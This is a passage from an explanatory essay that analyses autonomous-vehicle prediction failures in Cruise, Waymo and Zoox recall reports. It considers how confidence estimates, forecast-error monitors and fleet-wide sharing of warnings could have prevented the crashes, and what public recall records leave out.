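In the 2022 Cruise crash, the software predicted that an oncoming driver would turn right, but the driver went straight. The driver's speed was evidence against a turn. A car has to slow to roughly 12 mph for a tight right turn, and braking hard to that speed from 40 mph takes about 24 metres. If the driver was closer than that to the corner and had not slowed, the planner should have lowered its confidence in the forecast. This would have helped most before the Cruise car began its own turn. Once the car was in the intersection, a wider forecast covering both paths might have left it with nowhere safe to stop.

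After the crash, Cruise disabled such left turns across its fleet and reduced its service area. It reintroduced the turns gradually after a software update in July 2022 that improved its predictions. The company determined that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a Cruise car's collision with an articulated bus in San Francisco. The bus pulled out in front of the car, and the bus's rear section hid its front section. The software predicted that the hidden front was still moving forward and would pull the rear along with it. But the bus was slowing, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it from behind. Cruise updated all its vehicles two days later.

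Here the error was about how a vehicle moves, so adding more possible goals for the bus driver to the model would not have corrected it. But the rear section was visible, and its deceleration did not match the forecast. An alarm that tracked forecast errors could have detected the mismatch if it reacted quickly enough and gave sensor data more weight than the software's assumptions about the hidden part of the bus.

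The collisions described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) also involved an unusual vehicle. In Phoenix in December 2023, a truck was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo updated its software between December 20 and January 12.

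The pickup kept moving in this odd way, and persistent prediction errors are the easiest kind for a monitor to detect. But any warning the first car could have gathered would have helped the second only if the cars shared it. Each ego vehicle normally starts its belief about a road user from its prior. A company can lower that starting confidence across its fleet as soon as one car reports a road user it cannot predict, long before a software fix is ready.

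Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car that edges out of a driveway towards the Zoox vehicle's lane and then stops. The software could predict that the car would enter the lane and plan its path accordingly, leaving too little time to respond when the car stopped instead. In April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, but no one was injured.

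Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles. Simulations and analysis indicated that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, so two days later the company restarted service in areas with lower speed limits. It released a software update to the whole fleet on April 16 and 17 and then resumed full service.

A car that creeps forward could either stop or pull out. A planner with a sensible confidence estimate would have kept both possibilities in its forecast and could have chosen a speed that was safe for either. The case also shows that predicting the more alarming outcome is not always safer. The Zoox software predicted that the other driver would cut in, and the danger came from a plan that depended on this happening. The 2022 Cruise car likewise braked for a turn that never happened.

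### When caution causes the crash

Needless braking endangers people behind the car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise said possible causes included inaccurate predictions of the follower's path, lower sensor precision at close range, and mistaken reactions to something ahead. The regulator had opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions. The recall covered 1,194 vehicles. Cruise said software updates to perception, prediction and planning had greatly reduced the risk.

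Zoox reported a similar collision in San Francisco in April 2024. A motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test car and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind. Zoox imposed interim restrictions the next day and released updated software to its test fleet three months later.

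Lower confidence might have made these cases worse. If the planner had widened its forecast for the motorcyclist, it would have treated more of the road around the car as dangerous and might have been more likely to brake. The planner also needs to predict how the person behind will respond if it brakes, and to compare the danger of braking with the danger it is trying to avoid. Engineers should therefore test each alarm and fallback with a vehicle following closely, and count rear-end collisions even when the other driver is legally at fault.

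### What the public record leaves out

Published documents rarely show which prediction method a company uses. The NTSB's description of classes and goals in Uber's software is unusually specific. In a recall report, a company may state that its software made a wrong prediction without revealing whether the prediction came from a goal-based model, a neural network or a fixed rule, or whether the software already monitored its own errors. People outside the company must therefore judge from how the vehicles moved whether a confidence estimate would have prevented a particular crash, and they cannot test that judgement on the actual software.

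Recalls are also selective, because most start from collisions. They leave out wrong predictions that had no consequences and the times a safeguard worked. Cruise's count of left turns is a rare example of a total against which failures can be compared. For the other failures, outsiders cannot calculate how often the prediction went wrong or whether the update made such errors rarer. A company could make this possible by publishing the number of comparable encounters before and after each fix, along with the alarms and overrides in them.
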